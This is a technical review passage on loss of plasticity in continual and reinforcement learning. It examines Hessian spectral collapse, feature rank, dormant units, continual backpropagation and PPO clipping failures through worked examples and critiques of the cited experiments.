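The Hessian describes how the loss curves as the weights change. Each eigenvalue gives the curvature in one direction, and where it is near zero, the loss is flat or changes at a constant rate. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues measured the Hessian at the start of each new task, using the new task's data and the weights left over from the old one. On a sequence of ImageNet tasks, a conventionally trained classifier had a broad range of nonzero eigenvalues at task 50. By task 300, all but a few isolated eigenvalues had fallen towards zero, a change the researchers call *spectral collapse*.

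The claim concerns the curvature of the loss on a task that the network has yet to learn. At the end of a task, low curvature may even be a good sign, since some researchers associate flat regions of the loss with better generalisation.

To explain why collapse would prevent learning, Prakash and colleagues analyse a simplified ReLU network with one hidden layer. They train only the first layer's weights, keeping fixed the output weights and which units are active for each input. The output is then exactly linear in the trained weights, so the kernel stays constant throughout a task.

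With squared error, each step shrinks the part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by the factor 1 − αλ. Suppose that the network has a budget of *K* steps. A direction counts as fast if its error shrinks to at most a fraction γ of its initial size within the budget, which requires

*λ ≥ (1 − γ^(1/K)) / α*, or roughly *−ln γ / (αK)*.

The number of eigenvalues that pass this test is the ε-rank. In every other direction, more than a fraction γ of the error is still there at the end. If success means a final loss of at most *v*, where the loss is half the sum of squared errors, the network can succeed only if

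*γ‖r_slow‖ ≤ √(2v)*,

where *r_slow* is the part of the initial error in the slow directions.

In the two-state example with α = 0.25, *K* = 100 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.0042, so the eigenvalue of 0.0026 is slow and the ε-rank is 1. With targets of 0 and 1, the slow part of the error has length 0.72. At least 0.65 of it must remain after 100 steps, so the loss is at least 0.21 and the network can't reach a target loss of 0.1. With targets of 1 and 1, the slow part has length 0.035, and the same network easily reaches the target loss.

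The condition therefore depends on where the error lies as well as on how many directions are slow. Prakash and colleagues say the condition becomes impossible to satisfy once too many eigenvalues fall below the threshold, but this claim is stronger than their lemma supports. Their experiments with this network also used γ = 0.001, which means a direction counts as slow if more than a thousandth of its error would remain. A low ε-rank is thus far from proof that training must fail.

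The condition connects to the Hessian through a standard decomposition. Leaving out an averaging factor,

*H = JᵀCJ + R*.

*C* holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and *R* combines the current errors with the curvature of the outputs. For squared error, *C* is the identity, so the main part of the Hessian is *JᵀJ*, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the kernel *JJᵀ*. In a real network, *R* may not be small, because errors tend to be largest just after a task switch, when the researchers take their measurement.

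For classification, *C* also depends on the network's confidence. With two classes, it equals *p(1 − p)*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the correct class. This is 0.25 for an undecided network, but about 0.001 when *p* is 0.001. A network can therefore lose curvature just by becoming overconfident. Low curvature doesn't by itself mean a weak learning signal, because the gradient with respect to the output in the second case is still 0.999, close to the maximum. The equation linking low curvature to slow learning is an approximation near a reference point, and a confidently wrong network may start far from that point.

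Prakash and colleagues tested the simplified model on MNIST images with shuffled pixels. They proved that, for an infinitely wide network, shuffling doesn't change the expected kernel, because it preserves the inner products between images and the random initial weights are drawn the same way for every pixel. In a network with 1,000 hidden units, the kernel's rank stayed fairly flat over the sequence of tasks, but the rank of the version weighted by *C* fell along with training accuracy.

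This result does not support the argument about feature rank. Because the output weights are frozen, the kernel in this model has no *ΦΦᵀ* term. It depends on the inputs, the fixed output weights and the fixed pattern of active units, but not on the values of the features. Low-rank features therefore can't cause the model to lose plasticity. Any loss must come through *C*, and thus through the network's predictions.

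### Where the three ranks agree and where they differ

The three ranks contain the same information if only the final layer trains and the network has one output and a squared-error loss. In that case, the nonzero eigenvalues of the kernel and the Hessian are the squared singular values of the features, apart from the averaging factor. The ranks can differ if earlier layers also train or the loss changes.

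Prakash and colleagues link features to the Hessian in full networks by approximating each layer separately, assuming that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients flowing back into it. Under this assumption, the rank of the layer's part of the Hessian is the rank of its inputs multiplied by the rank of those gradients. If the final layer receives 20 feature directions and 5 gradient directions, its part has rank 100, and halving the feature directions reduces this to 50. Low-rank features therefore remove curvature from the final layer, but the curvature in earlier layers depends on those layers' own inputs. On the shuffled-pixel task, the Hessian still collapsed in networks trained with a reward for high feature rank.

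Wang and colleagues tested how well each measure of rank predicts learning. They trained small ReLU networks on long sequences of supervised tasks and saved checkpoints. They then trained each checkpoint on a held-out task for a fixed number of gradient steps and measured the fraction by which its loss fell. The table shows how often, in a pair of checkpoints, the one with the higher rank also learned more. Random guessing would be right half the time.

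| Measure | Regression, 1 step | Regression, 100 steps | Shuffled MNIST, 1 step | Shuffled MNIST, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature entropy rank | 70% | 70% | 86% | 87% |
| NTK rank | 77% | 78% | not measured | not measured |
| Hessian rank | 73% | 75% | 82% | 72% |
| Optimization readiness | 99% | 98% | 91% | 90% |

The NTK and Hessian ranks use the squared count with a 99 percent threshold. Wang and colleagues' own measure, *optimization readiness*, multiplies the squared size of the gradient, relative to the loss, by a score for how well the gradients from small batches agree. Unlike the feature and NTK ranks, it uses the new task's labels, so it can reflect whether the error lies in a direction the network can correct.

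All the rank measures predicted learning better than chance, but the whole-network measures were not consistently better than feature rank. On MNIST, feature rank predicted learning better than Hessian rank, and its advantage grew with the number of steps. The regression networks had only five units in each hidden layer, which leaves feature rank little room to vary. The test also compared checkpoints from the same kind of training run, in which both rank and learning ability can drift over time. A rank that falls during training could therefore predict learning ability well without affecting it.

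## Evidence from agents trained on sequences of tasks

Agents often learn the later tasks in a sequence worse than a fresh network would, but few of the experiments showing this also measured feature rank. In those that did, some agents that learned poorly had low rank, but others learned poorly even though their rank had not consistently fallen.

### Rainbow on repeating Atari games

Besides the ten-game Atari cycle described earlier, Abbas and colleagues trained Rainbow on a cycle of five games. The agent kept its weights and replay buffer each time the game changed. Since the buffer held only 1 million frames, the old game's frames soon dropped out of it. The longest runs lasted 2 billion interactions and took 50 days.

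In the five-game cycle, the agent did fairly well on its first visits. In most games it then learned more slowly on each return and usually finished with a lower score, until it stopped improving. Performance also declined when visits lasted 10 million or 50 million frames instead of the usual 20 million, and when DQN replaced Rainbow. Each curve in the five-game experiment averages only five runs, so Abbas and colleagues claim only that the results show such failures can happen.

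Their baseline was an agent that resets its weights, replay buffer and optimiser at every switch between games. They estimated its scores instead of running it, by recording a fresh Rainbow agent's learning curve on its first visit to each game and repeating that curve for every later visit. A real reset agent should match the curve on average, although its scores would vary from visit to visit.

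Milder changes did less harm. The researchers also cycled Rainbow through the modes of one Atari game at a time, where modes are variants with slightly different rules. Rainbow clearly lost plasticity in Breakout, mostly in modes that let the player catch or steer the ball. In Space Invaders it kept performing well in all modes but one. In Freeway it recovered faster on later visits to a mode and beat its earlier scores, so old weights can also help.

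To see what had changed inside the network, the researchers compared the cycling agent with one that had spent the same number of frames on Alien but played nothing else. On the tenth visit, the cycling agent's weights moved only 20 percent as far as on its first, compared with 75 percent for the Alien-only agent. The cycling agent still had a large loss, which should have produced large gradients, but its gradients had shrunk almost to zero. The Alien-only agent had done much less training, so part of the difference may come from the number of updates rather than from switching games.

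The gradients probably shrank because most units had started outputting zero. Rainbow's network splits into two streams, each with a hidden layer of 512 ReLU units, and less than 1 percent of the units in these layers produced a nonzero output. The convolutional layers stayed active, but their gradients have to pass back through these mostly inactive layers.

Abbas and colleagues then replaced ReLU with the concatenated ReLU, or CReLU:

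*CReLU(x) = [ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)]*.

CReLU turns an input of −3 into the outputs 0 and 3, whereas ReLU would give only 0. One of the two outputs is nonzero unless the input is exactly zero, so about half of the outputs always stay active. With CReLU, Rainbow matched or beat both the reset baseline and its own earlier visits in all five games. Doubling the outputs also enlarges the next layer, but a CReLU network with fewer weights than the original network kept its plasticity too. When agents trained on a single game for 100 million frames, CReLU and ReLU did about equally well, so CReLU's advantage was specific to changing games. CReLU didn't prevent forgetting, and the agent still had to relearn each game on every visit.

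This is strong evidence that Rainbow lost plasticity and that keeping units active helped. But it provides little evidence about rank, which the researchers did not measure. Features can have high rank even when most units are silent in any given state, because different states can activate different units. If each of 512 states activated a different one of 512 units, only 0.2 percent of the outputs would be nonzero, but the features would have the full rank of 512.

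### An ant on changing floors

Dohare and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints, which earns most of its reward by moving forwards. Every 2 million steps, they changed the friction between its feet and the floor to a random value between 0.02 and 2, so the ant had to adapt how it walked. The policy and value networks each had two hidden layers of 256 units. They measured later learning by the reward per episode, averaged over 100 runs. They compared this with the agent's own performance before the first change and with other versions of PPO, but not with a fresh network.

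Standard PPO did well for the first 2 million steps and then got worse with successive changes. Setting both of Adam's averaging constants to 0.99, which prevents the oversized steps described earlier, helped a lot but did not stop the decline. Adding L2 regularisation largely preserved performance, as did combining a weaker L2 penalty with *continual backpropagation*, an algorithm that replaces a few little-used units during training.

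Continual backpropagation estimates how much each hidden unit contributes to the next layer. If unit *i* has output *hᵢ* and outgoing weights *wᵢₖ*, its utility *uᵢ* is a running average:

*uᵢ ← ηuᵢ + (1 − η)|hᵢ| Σₖ |wᵢₖ|*, with *η = 0.99*.

A dead unit has a utility of zero. A unit that always outputs 0.5 and has outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 has a utility of 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. A unit that always outputs 3 but has outgoing weights of 0.01 and 0.02 has a utility of 3 × (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.09, so the algorithm would replace it before the other unit even though it is more active.

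After every ordinary gradient step, the algorithm does the following in each layer:

1. It updates every unit's utility and age.
2. It counts the units older than a *maturity threshold* and multiplies the count by a small *replacement rate*. It adds the result to a running total.
3. When the total exceeds 1, it picks the mature unit with the lowest utility and subtracts 1 from the total.
4. It draws new random incoming weights for that unit from the initial distribution, and sets the unit's outgoing weights, utility and age to zero.

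The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't disturb what the network has already learned. Its utility also starts at zero, which would make it the next unit replaced if the maturity threshold didn't protect it while those weights grow. For the ant, the replacement rate was 0.0001 and the threshold was 10,000 updates. A layer of 256 mature units therefore replaces one about every 39 updates. This slows to about one every 78 updates in the long run, when roughly half of the units are new enough to be protected.

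The algorithm can raise the rank by replacing dead units, but it doesn't optimize rank directly. If two active units duplicate each other, it keeps both because both have high utility.

Dohare and colleagues report rank for a separate experiment in which friction stayed constant for 50 million steps. Standard PPO improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed. By 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units became dormant, and srank (called "stable rank" in the paper) fell markedly. With continual backpropagation and L2 regularisation, the agent kept improving, few units went dormant, and srank stayed high.

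The researchers did not report rank for the experiment with changing friction, in which the agent faced a sequence of tasks. They reported it only for the experiment with constant friction, where the task never changed. They acknowledge that reward fell in that experiment both because the agent forgot a good way of walking and because it then failed to relearn it.

It is also unclear which change inside the network mattered, because continual backpropagation with L2 kept units active, weights steady and srank high at the same time. L2 alone does not explain the method's success. In combination, an L2 strength of 0.0001 was enough, but L2 by itself worked only at 0.001, which made the weights so small that the agent got stuck with a mediocre policy. In a preliminary comparison, ReDo, which periodically resets dormant units, was combined with the weaker L2 penalty. This combination did much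 better than standard PPO, but its performance still declined, and it did worse than L2 alone at the higher strength. Refreshing dormant units may therefore not be sufficient, although ReDo and continual backpropagation also differ in how they choose and reset units.

### Thirty sets of targets for the same images

In 2022, Lyle and colleagues ruled out poor exploration as an explanation by training networks on 1,000 fixed MNIST images with 30 successive sets of targets. Each set consisted of the outputs of a newly initialised network. Each trained network kept its weights from one set to the next and trained for the same number of steps on each. They compared its final squared error on later sets with its final error on the first set, which it had started with fresh weights.

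Small networks had increasing error on successive sets of targets. Only heavily over-parameterised networks, with around a million weights for the 1,000 images, did better on later targets than on early ones.

Two other kinds of target gave similar results. One was a rapidly varying sine of the random network's outputs, as in the group's 2023 probe. The other was whether a digit was below a threshold that rose by one with each task. Some larger networks kept their capacity on the easier targets but lost it on the less structured ones. Whether a network is over-parameterised thus depends on the difficulty of its tasks, and a size that protects an agent in one environment may be too small in another.

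The researchers plotted srank and the fixed-cut-off count alongside the error in these experiments, but they didn't report how well either predicted the error.

### Probing Atari agents partway through training

To find out whether ordinary agents have the same problem, Lyle and colleagues trained DQN, QR-DQN and Rainbow on five Atari games for 50 million frames, saving a checkpoint every million frames. They then trained copies of the checkpoints to match random networks. Each agent and game had five training runs and ten random networks, giving 50 trials per checkpoint. The paper gives the length of this second training stage as 50,000 steps in the main text but 10,000 in an appendix.

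The modestly higher errors of later checkpoints may overstate the loss of plasticity. The inputs came from each checkpoint's own replay buffer, so later checkpoints had to fit different and probably more varied states. The targets also lacked the offset that the group used in its 2023 probe to avoid penalising agents with large value estimates.

Later checkpoints were worse at fitting new targets even in games with frequent rewards, where rank, as measured by the fixed-cut-off count, showed no consistent decline. If low rank were the sole cause of lost plasticity, agents should have kept their plasticity in these games. However, the comparison is imperfect because the two sets of experiments used partly different agents, and Rainbow's count did fall in most games.

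### Feature rank and game scores

Lyle and colleagues also compared feature rank with scores in the games where Rainbow doesn't reach human level. Most of the games fell into two clusters. In one, the rank was low and the agent scored less than half as much as a human. In the other, the rank was high and the agent tended to score better.

The researchers concluded that a high enough rank appears to be necessary for progress but not sufficient. An agent with varied features can still explore badly, have an unsuitable optimiser, or fail to work out which actions led to a reward. In Tennis, Solaris and Private Eye, for example, agents did not make consistent progress, and the kind of rank collapse that the researchers could prevent did not seem to be the reason.

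A correlation between games is weak evidence that high rank is necessary. Sparse rewards can lower both rank and score, because they give the network little to fit and the agent few chances to score. The paper also includes a more informative comparison within a single game. The researchers altered Pong so that the agent lost nothing when its opponent scored. In one unlucky run, the features collapsed, and the agent began to learn only after their rank had recovered.

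The timing fits the idea that the agent needed a higher rank. But the first rewards might have caused both changes, by giving the network nonzero targets that spread out its features and by showing the agent what to do. The run also shows that an agent can recover from a rank collapse without intervention. Since these scores measure progress on the current game, they are only indirect evidence about later tasks.

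### Trouble between particular pairs of tasks

Ahn and colleagues offer negative transfer as an alternative explanation for poor learning on later tasks. They trained agents with soft actor-critic (SAC) and PPO on the robot-arm sequence described earlier, where agents failed at push-wall after learning sweep-into. They trained for 3 million steps per task and compared the agents' success rates with those of agents trained from scratch.

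They also measured four possible signs of lost plasticity. On push-wall, the networks had many dormant units and low feature rank, as expected after a loss of plasticity. But the Hessian's srank was high and the weights were still changing a lot, which suggests the opposite. The low feature rank is hard to interpret because they measured it during the failed task, when the agent may have been seeing less varied states.

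Another test points more directly to interference. *Progress & Compress*, an older method for continual learning, trains a new learner on each task and gives it features from a separate network that stores earlier knowledge. The researchers reset the learner's weights and trained it with and without the stored features. SAC learned push-wall without them but struggled again with them, so the most likely cause is what those features contained.

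To see how common negative transfer was, the researchers chose 24 tasks that agents can master from scratch, divided them into eight groups, and ran 780 two-task experiments. The results depended on the tasks, their order and the algorithm. With SAC, plate-sliding tasks rarely caused trouble, whether they came first or second. Pushing tasks did little harm to later tasks but were hard to learn after other tasks. Sweeping tasks were also hard to learn after other tasks, and they made later tasks harder to learn. Negative transfer was generally more severe with PPO than with SAC.

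The researchers then built three sequences of eight tasks. In "Easy", no pair of consecutive tasks had shown negative transfer. "Hard" included six pairs that had, and "Random" put eight tasks in random order. The table gives the average success rate on each task minus the rate for agents trained from scratch, so −0.5 means agents succeeded 50 percentage points less often.

| Method | Easy | Hard | Random |
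|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, keeping its weights | −0.096 | −0.500 | −0.193 |
| PPO, keeping its weights | −0.379 | −0.624 | −0.425 |
| SAC with Reset & Distill | −0.002 | −0.041 | −0.014 |
| PPO with Reset & Distill | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.013 |

Reset & Distill trains a fresh network on each task, then trains a second network to imitate its actions, along with stored examples from earlier tasks. The second network retains what was learned on earlier tasks, so the first doesn't have to. Resetting would fix either a general loss of plasticity or negative transfer, so the method's success doesn't show which problem the agents had.

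Comparing Easy with Hard is more revealing, because both sequences involve the same amount of training. SAC lost about five times as much on the Hard sequence, so most of its trouble there seems to come from which tasks followed which. PPO did poorly even on the Easy sequence. If the chosen task pairs were safe for PPO too, the harm must have built up over the eight tasks, as one would expect from a general loss of plasticity.

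Results from PPO agents that rehearsed old tasks also fit this reading. Adding InFeR, a penalty that preserves some of a network's initial features, reduced their deficit from 0.425 to 0.075 on Easy but only from 0.608 to 0.463 on Hard. PPO may therefore have suffered from both problems. The paper reports no feature ranks for these longer sequences, so we can't tell whether rank fell more on Easy or on Hard.

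### Eight games at once

A falling rank can also accompany failure when an agent trains on all its tasks at once rather than in sequence. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a single UniZero model on eight Atari games together. UniZero is a world model, a network that learns to predict the results of actions, and it plans by searching through those predictions. The shared model soon mastered Pong and made steady progress in Hero. In Seaquest and Chopper Command, its performance improved at first and then collapsed.

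As the scores collapsed, the share of dormant units rose sharply, the model's internal state vectors grew much longer, and the effective rank of its features fell markedly. Pu and colleagues don't report how far the effective rank fell. They cite Dohare's group for the measure, and that group uses "effective rank" to mean the entropy rank.

They call the failure a collapse of plasticity, but they didn't test whether the model could learn a new game or compare it with a fresh network on a probe task. They partly attribute the failure to conflicting gradients, which could stall even a perfectly plastic network. Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss gradients are (3, 1) for Pong and (−1, 1) for Seaquest. Training on both games follows their sum, (2, 2), which is perpendicular to Seaquest's gradient, so a small step improves Pong and has almost no effect on Seaquest.

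Pu and colleagues got their largest and most consistent improvement by replacing part of the network with a *mixture of experts*, a set of smaller subnetworks of which only a few process each input. This partly separates the games' gradients, and it also kept more units active. On a larger set of 26 games, the shared UniZero model had a mean score of 0.31, where 1 is human level. Their full redesign, ScaleZero, had a mean of 0.39, about the same as the 0.38 for 26 separate UniZero models. However, the median was 0.16 for both shared models and 0.21 for the separate ones.

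In these experiments, falling rank was associated with a collapse in performance in only some games. Pong remained easy for the same model, which fits the earlier argument that low rank hurts performance on a task only if the task needs the missing directions.

### Long sequences in 2026

*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* compares PPO and several variants designed for continual learning with two methods that don't use backpropagation, evolution strategies and a genetic algorithm. Each run had 20 tasks, and at every switch the researchers shifted the agent's observations, altered the physics or layout of the environment, or reversed the effects of the agent's actions. They measured later learning by the reward at the end of training on each task and the total reward during training, averaged over ten trials.

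PPO lost plasticity, while the genetic algorithm was the most plastic method. The evolved networks did not accumulate dormant units, and their weights drifted far from their initial values without a loss of plasticity. A large distance from initialisation therefore isn't harmful in itself, although it may still be a problem for gradient descent.

The paper reports the rank of the neural tangent kernel rather than that of the features. This rank varied with the current task for every method, and it fell even in methods that kept learning, so a fall is weak evidence of lost plasticity. The kernel also describes the effect of a gradient step, so a low-rank kernel need not hinder a genetic algorithm, which takes no gradient steps.

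*Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) tests whether an agent later adapts better if it preserves a structured neighbourhood of policies instead of a single policy. It isn't designed to isolate one cause within a network.

### Which experiments measured both

| Experiment | Baseline for later learning | Rank reported |
|---|---|---|
| Atari cycles, Abbas and colleagues | A fresh agent's first visit | None |
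| Ant with changing friction, Dohare and colleagues | Performance before the first change, and other versions of PPO | None |
| Eight robot-arm tasks, Ahn and colleagues | Training from scratch | None |
| Ant with constant friction, Dohare and colleagues | No later task | srank |
| Feature rank against Atari scores, Lyle and colleagues | No later task | Fixed-cut-off count |
| Eight Atari games at once, Pu and colleagues | No later task | Effective rank |
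| Twenty tasks, *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* | Other training methods | Kernel rank only |
| Thirty targets on MNIST, Lyle and colleagues | The same network on its first targets | srank and fixed-cut-off count |
| Atari checkpoints with random targets, Lyle and colleagues | Earlier checkpoints | srank and fixed-cut-off count |
| Three robot-arm tasks, Ahn and colleagues | Training from scratch | Feature rank |

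Only the last three experiments measured both feature rank and later learning in the same networks. Of these, only the robot-arm experiment used a real sequence of reinforcement-learning tasks. The MNIST networks were not reinforcement-learning agents, and the Atari agents had each trained on a single game before being tested on an artificial probe. In the robot-arm experiment, which had three tasks, low feature rank coincided with failure on push-wall, but negative transfer explains that failure at least as well as low rank does.

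A better test would measure feature rank at each switch, on states from the new task, before training on it begins. Researchers could then check whether the agents with the lowest rank fell furthest behind a fresh network. They would also need to check for negative transfer in the two ways described earlier, by varying the preceding task and by adding a random probe.

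## Rank collapse in policy-gradient agents such as PPO

PPO's policy features lost rank in most of the environments that Moalla and colleagues tested, and in several of them the agent's performance collapsed too. Bootstrapping can't directly explain the falling rank, because the policy network doesn't learn to match value estimates. The rank also fell despite clipping, which should keep each change to the policy small.

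### What clipping should prevent

PPO first plays with its current policy, π_old, to collect a batch of experience. It then trains on that batch for several passes. For each action in the batch, it estimates an *advantage* Â, which is positive if the action turned out better than the value network predicted. As training changes the policy π, the ratio

*ρ = π(a | s) / π_old(a | s)*

measures how much more likely the action has become. PPO maximises the average of

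*min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)*,

where *clip* replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit, and ε is often 0.1 or 0.2.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and an action had a probability of 0.30. If its advantage is positive, the objective increases with the action's probability up to 0.33. Above that, it is flat and the sample contributes no gradient. If the advantage is negative, the gradient becomes zero once the probability falls below 0.27. The minimum in the formula preserves the gradient when the probability has moved the wrong way. For example, if the advantage is positive but the probability has dropped to 0.20, the sample still pushes it back up.

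Clipping should limit the harm that one bad batch can do before the agent collects fresh data. A batch collected under the old policy is reliable for improving the new one only while the two policies stay close, and clipping helps keep them close with little computation.

But clipping only removes the incentive to push a probability ratio farther past the limit, as *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) explains, so nothing pulls back a ratio that has overshot. Clipping also applies only to sampled actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists poor value estimates and too many passes over old data among the ways PPO can still fail.

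### Rank in Atari games and simulated robots

Moalla and colleagues trained PPO on six Atari games and four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator (Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Hopper). They ran each configuration five times and measured the PCA-style rank of the policy's features.

| | Atari | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | 6 games, ReLU units | 4 bodies, each with tanh and with ReLU units |
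| Units in the last hidden layer | 512 | 64 |
| Training length | 100 million frames | 5 million frames |
| Passes over each batch | 4, 6 or 8 | 10, 15 or 20 |
| Policy rank declined | 5 of 6 games | 7 of 8 settings |
| Performance collapsed | 3 of 6 games | 3 of 4 bodies |

The researchers varied the number of passes over each batch to control how closely the network fits it before the data change. Extra passes made the rank fall sooner, but they also add gradient steps, so the total amount of training could be responsible. In Phoenix, the standard four passes also led to collapse when the researchers doubled the length of training, which gives as many gradient steps as eight passes in a run of normal length. Extra passes therefore seem to hasten the collapse rather than cause it.

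In every environment, the inputs to the last hidden layer's activation functions grew steadily during training, and the policy's rank usually fell later. Qbert was the only game without a decline in rank, apart from one run that failed at the start. Three of the four bodies lost rank even with tanh units, so dead ReLU units can't be the whole explanation.

The value network did not usually cause the policy's collapse. It shared no layers with the policy network, and in Phoenix its rank was still high when the policy collapsed. In most environments, its rank fell only after performance had dropped and rewards had become rarer. In Gravitar, however, where rewards are rare from the start, the value network lost rank first.

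To measure plasticity, the researchers trained copies of both networks to match the outputs of a randomly initialised network, using states visited by the random network's own policy. The remaining error increased over the course of the agents' training for both networks, and the policy's error rose sharply around the time of the rank collapse. Each copy started with a fresh optimiser, so Adam's old averages can't explain the increase. The Atari probe made only one pass over 36,000 steps of experience, or about 140 gradient steps, so it measures how quickly a network starts to adapt rather than what it could eventually learn. Each agent trained on a single game or body, so these experiments don't test learning across a sequence of tasks.

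### A policy that ignores the state

In the collapsed Atari agents, essentially every unit in the last hidden layer was dead, so the feature vector was zero in every state and the final layer could output only its biases. For example, a policy with three actions and biases of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 would choose those actions with probabilities 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, whatever was on the screen.

Such a policy has high entropy, so an experimenter who monitors only entropy might conclude that the agent is exploring well. Moalla and colleagues instead measured how much the action probabilities varied between states, and found no variation. This failure differs from the more familiar *entropy collapse*, in which a policy becomes nearly deterministic and stops trying other actions.

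Once all features are zero, further training can't revive them, because neither the final-layer weights nor the earlier layers receive any gradient. Only the final layer's biases can still change, so the agent can learn which actions are best on average but not which suit a particular state. Dead units are enough to explain this failure, so the end state is weak evidence about whether low rank would block learning if the units were still active.

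The robot-control runs were less uniform. With continuous actions, the policy's variation between states sometimes dropped and sometimes exploded.

### How clipping fails when features line up

Around the time of the collapse, the ratios that were below 1 − ε fell far below it. In Phoenix, Moalla and colleagues found no significant relationship between these ratios and rank while the features were rich, but they found a clear one once the features were very poor. They put the boundary between these two regimes at single-digit ranks for Atari. The relationship did not appear in Qbert or Gravitar, where no run had more than 510 dead units out of 512.

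They use a toy network to explain the failure. Its last hidden layer has one live unit, whose output φ is fixed in each state. Two final-layer weights, θ₁ and θ₂, determine the probabilities of two actions:

*π(a₁ | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ − θ₂)φ(s)))*.

Suppose that φ is 1 in state *x* and 3 in state *y*, and that the two weights start out equal. Action *a₁* then has a probability of 0.50 in both states, and with ε = 0.1 the upper limit is 0.55. Now train on *x* alone, where *a₁* has a positive advantage:

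1. The difference θ₁ − θ₂ grows to about 0.20. The probability in *x* reaches 0.55, and clipping removes the gradient.
2. In *y*, the same difference counts three times as much, so the probability there has risen to 0.65.
3. The ratio in *y* is now 1.29. Clipping the sample from *y* couldn't have prevented this, because that sample didn't cause the change.

In the researchers' simulation, the steps alternate between the two states, and *a₁* is good in both. State *y* passes its limit first, and training on *x* keeps pushing it further past that limit. If the features have opposite signs, which tanh units allow, each state's update instead lowers the probability of the good action in the other state.

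With more features, clipping each state separately works if the feature vectors are perpendicular. As the rank falls towards 1, the vectors line up, so a final-layer update for one state also changes the policy in others. Tang and colleagues analysed this effect as churn, and here it makes clipping ineffective.

In the toy example, the probabilities in two states with identical features would not overshoot, because both would reach 0.55 together. A ratio can still move outside the clipping range if the agent sampled different actions in the two states. Suppose the policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 in both states, and the batch contains the first action in *x* and the second in *y*. Clipping allows training to raise the first action's probability to 0.99 in *x*. Because the states have the same features, the second action's probability in *y* then falls to 0.01, giving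 a ratio of 0.1, below the lower limit of 0.9.

Moalla and colleagues propose a vicious circle in which poor features weaken PPO's clipping, and the larger policy changes that result damage the features further. The toy example supports only the first step, because the toy network's features never change. The evidence for the second step is mostly that the policy changes grow and the features worsen at about the same time.

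A stronger penalty on policy change does not necessarily help. *Local Guidance, Global Impact* (2026) reports that PPO with a penalty on changes in its action probabilities collapsed in Procgen, a set of procedurally generated games, at every penalty strength tried. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that PPO also struggled when an environment's dynamics changed gradually. Both results concern performance rather than rank, but they fit the view that limiting changes in a policy's outputs isn't enough to keep it adaptable.

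### Limiting changes to the features

Moalla and colleagues therefore extended the limit from the policy's outputs to its features. Their method, *Proximal Feature Optimization* (PFO), adds the penalty

*E[Σₜ ‖z(sₜ) − z_old(sₜ)‖²]*,

where *z* is the vector of inputs to the last hidden layer's activation functions and *z_old* is the same vector in the policy that collected the batch. The penalty uses these inputs because a dead unit's output would pass no gradient. A second version covers every hidden layer.

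"No Representation, No Trust" compares Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO) with sharing layers between the policy and value networks, and with two changes to Adam. One resets Adam's running averages for each new batch, and the other makes its average of squared gradients adapt faster. The comparison uses environments where collapse was most severe and combines runs with different numbers of passes over each batch, giving 15 runs per method in each environment.

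| Change | Policy rank | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| PFO | Rose | No collapse in Phoenix or Name This Game |
| Shared layers, frequent rewards | Fewer very high and very low values | Fewer collapses |
| Shared layers, rare rewards (Gravitar) | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Either change to Adam | Rose on Atari | Sometimes better, but some runs still collapsed |

PFO also reduced the number of dead units, the error on the probe task and how far ratios exceeded their limits. This is good evidence that stabilising the features helps, but not that the higher rank was responsible. The final layer computes the action probabilities from these features, so keeping the features close to their old values also directly limits changes to the policy. PFO could therefore limit the ratios even if it had no effect on rank.

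When the policy and value networks shared layers in Phoenix and Name This Game, the highest ranks disappeared along with the lowest, yet the agents performed well. Avoiding an extremely low rank seems to matter more than having a high one. Hiding 90 percent of the rewards in Phoenix made sharing harmful, as it was in Gravitar. Apparently, a value network with few rewards to predict can degrade the features it shares with the policy.

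Moalla and colleagues say that the causal connection between features, clipping and performance holds mainly near collapse, and not necessarily throughout training. They still recommend acting early, because the features deteriorate gradually before they fail. Their networks were fairly small and lacked the normalisation layers that many newer agents use.

### Shrinking action noise and the Hessian

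When actions are continuous, PPO adds noise to the network's mean action, and the standard deviation of that noise, σ, often shrinks during training. This can cause a different kind of low rank. In October 2026, Grieco and colleagues proved that a shrinking σ can limit the effective rank of the Hessian. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* links a collapse of this rank at the start of a new task to a failure to learn.

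For one sampled action, they split the Hessian of PPO's objective into two parts:

*H = W(G/σ² + R/σ)*.

*W* is the ratio times the advantage, or zero if clipping has removed the sample's gradient. *G* depends on the first derivatives of the mean action with respect to the weights, and *R* on the second derivatives. If the action has *n* dimensions, such as seven joint commands, *G* has rank at most *n*. Over a batch of *N* samples, the *G* terms together have rank at most *nN*. As σ shrinks, the 1/σ² factor on the *G* terms grows faster than the 1/σ factor on the *R* terms. The *G* terms therefore dominate, and in the limit the srank of the batch's Hessian is at most *nN*.

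The noise may have to become very small before this matters. Suppose the *G* part contributes one direction and the *R* part contributes 100 others, all equally strong when σ is 1. Srank is then 100, and it is still 90 when σ is 0.001. It falls to 1 only when σ reaches 0.0001.

The theorem assumes Gaussian noise with the same σ in every action dimension, and a batch in which the *G* parts don't cancel out. The proof also keeps the standardised noise, (*a* − mean)/σ, fixed as σ shrinks, which is reasonable only if the policy that collected the data had a similarly small σ.

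Even then, *nN* can be too large to be a useful bound. In the paper's robot-arm experiment, *n* is 7 and each minibatch has 24,576 samples, so the bound is 172,032. The policy network has only about 6,700 weights, and its Hessian's rank cannot exceed that number. A minibatch of 128 samples and eight action dimensions would give a more meaningful bound of 1,024. For the loss averaged over unlimited experience, *nN* gives no bound.

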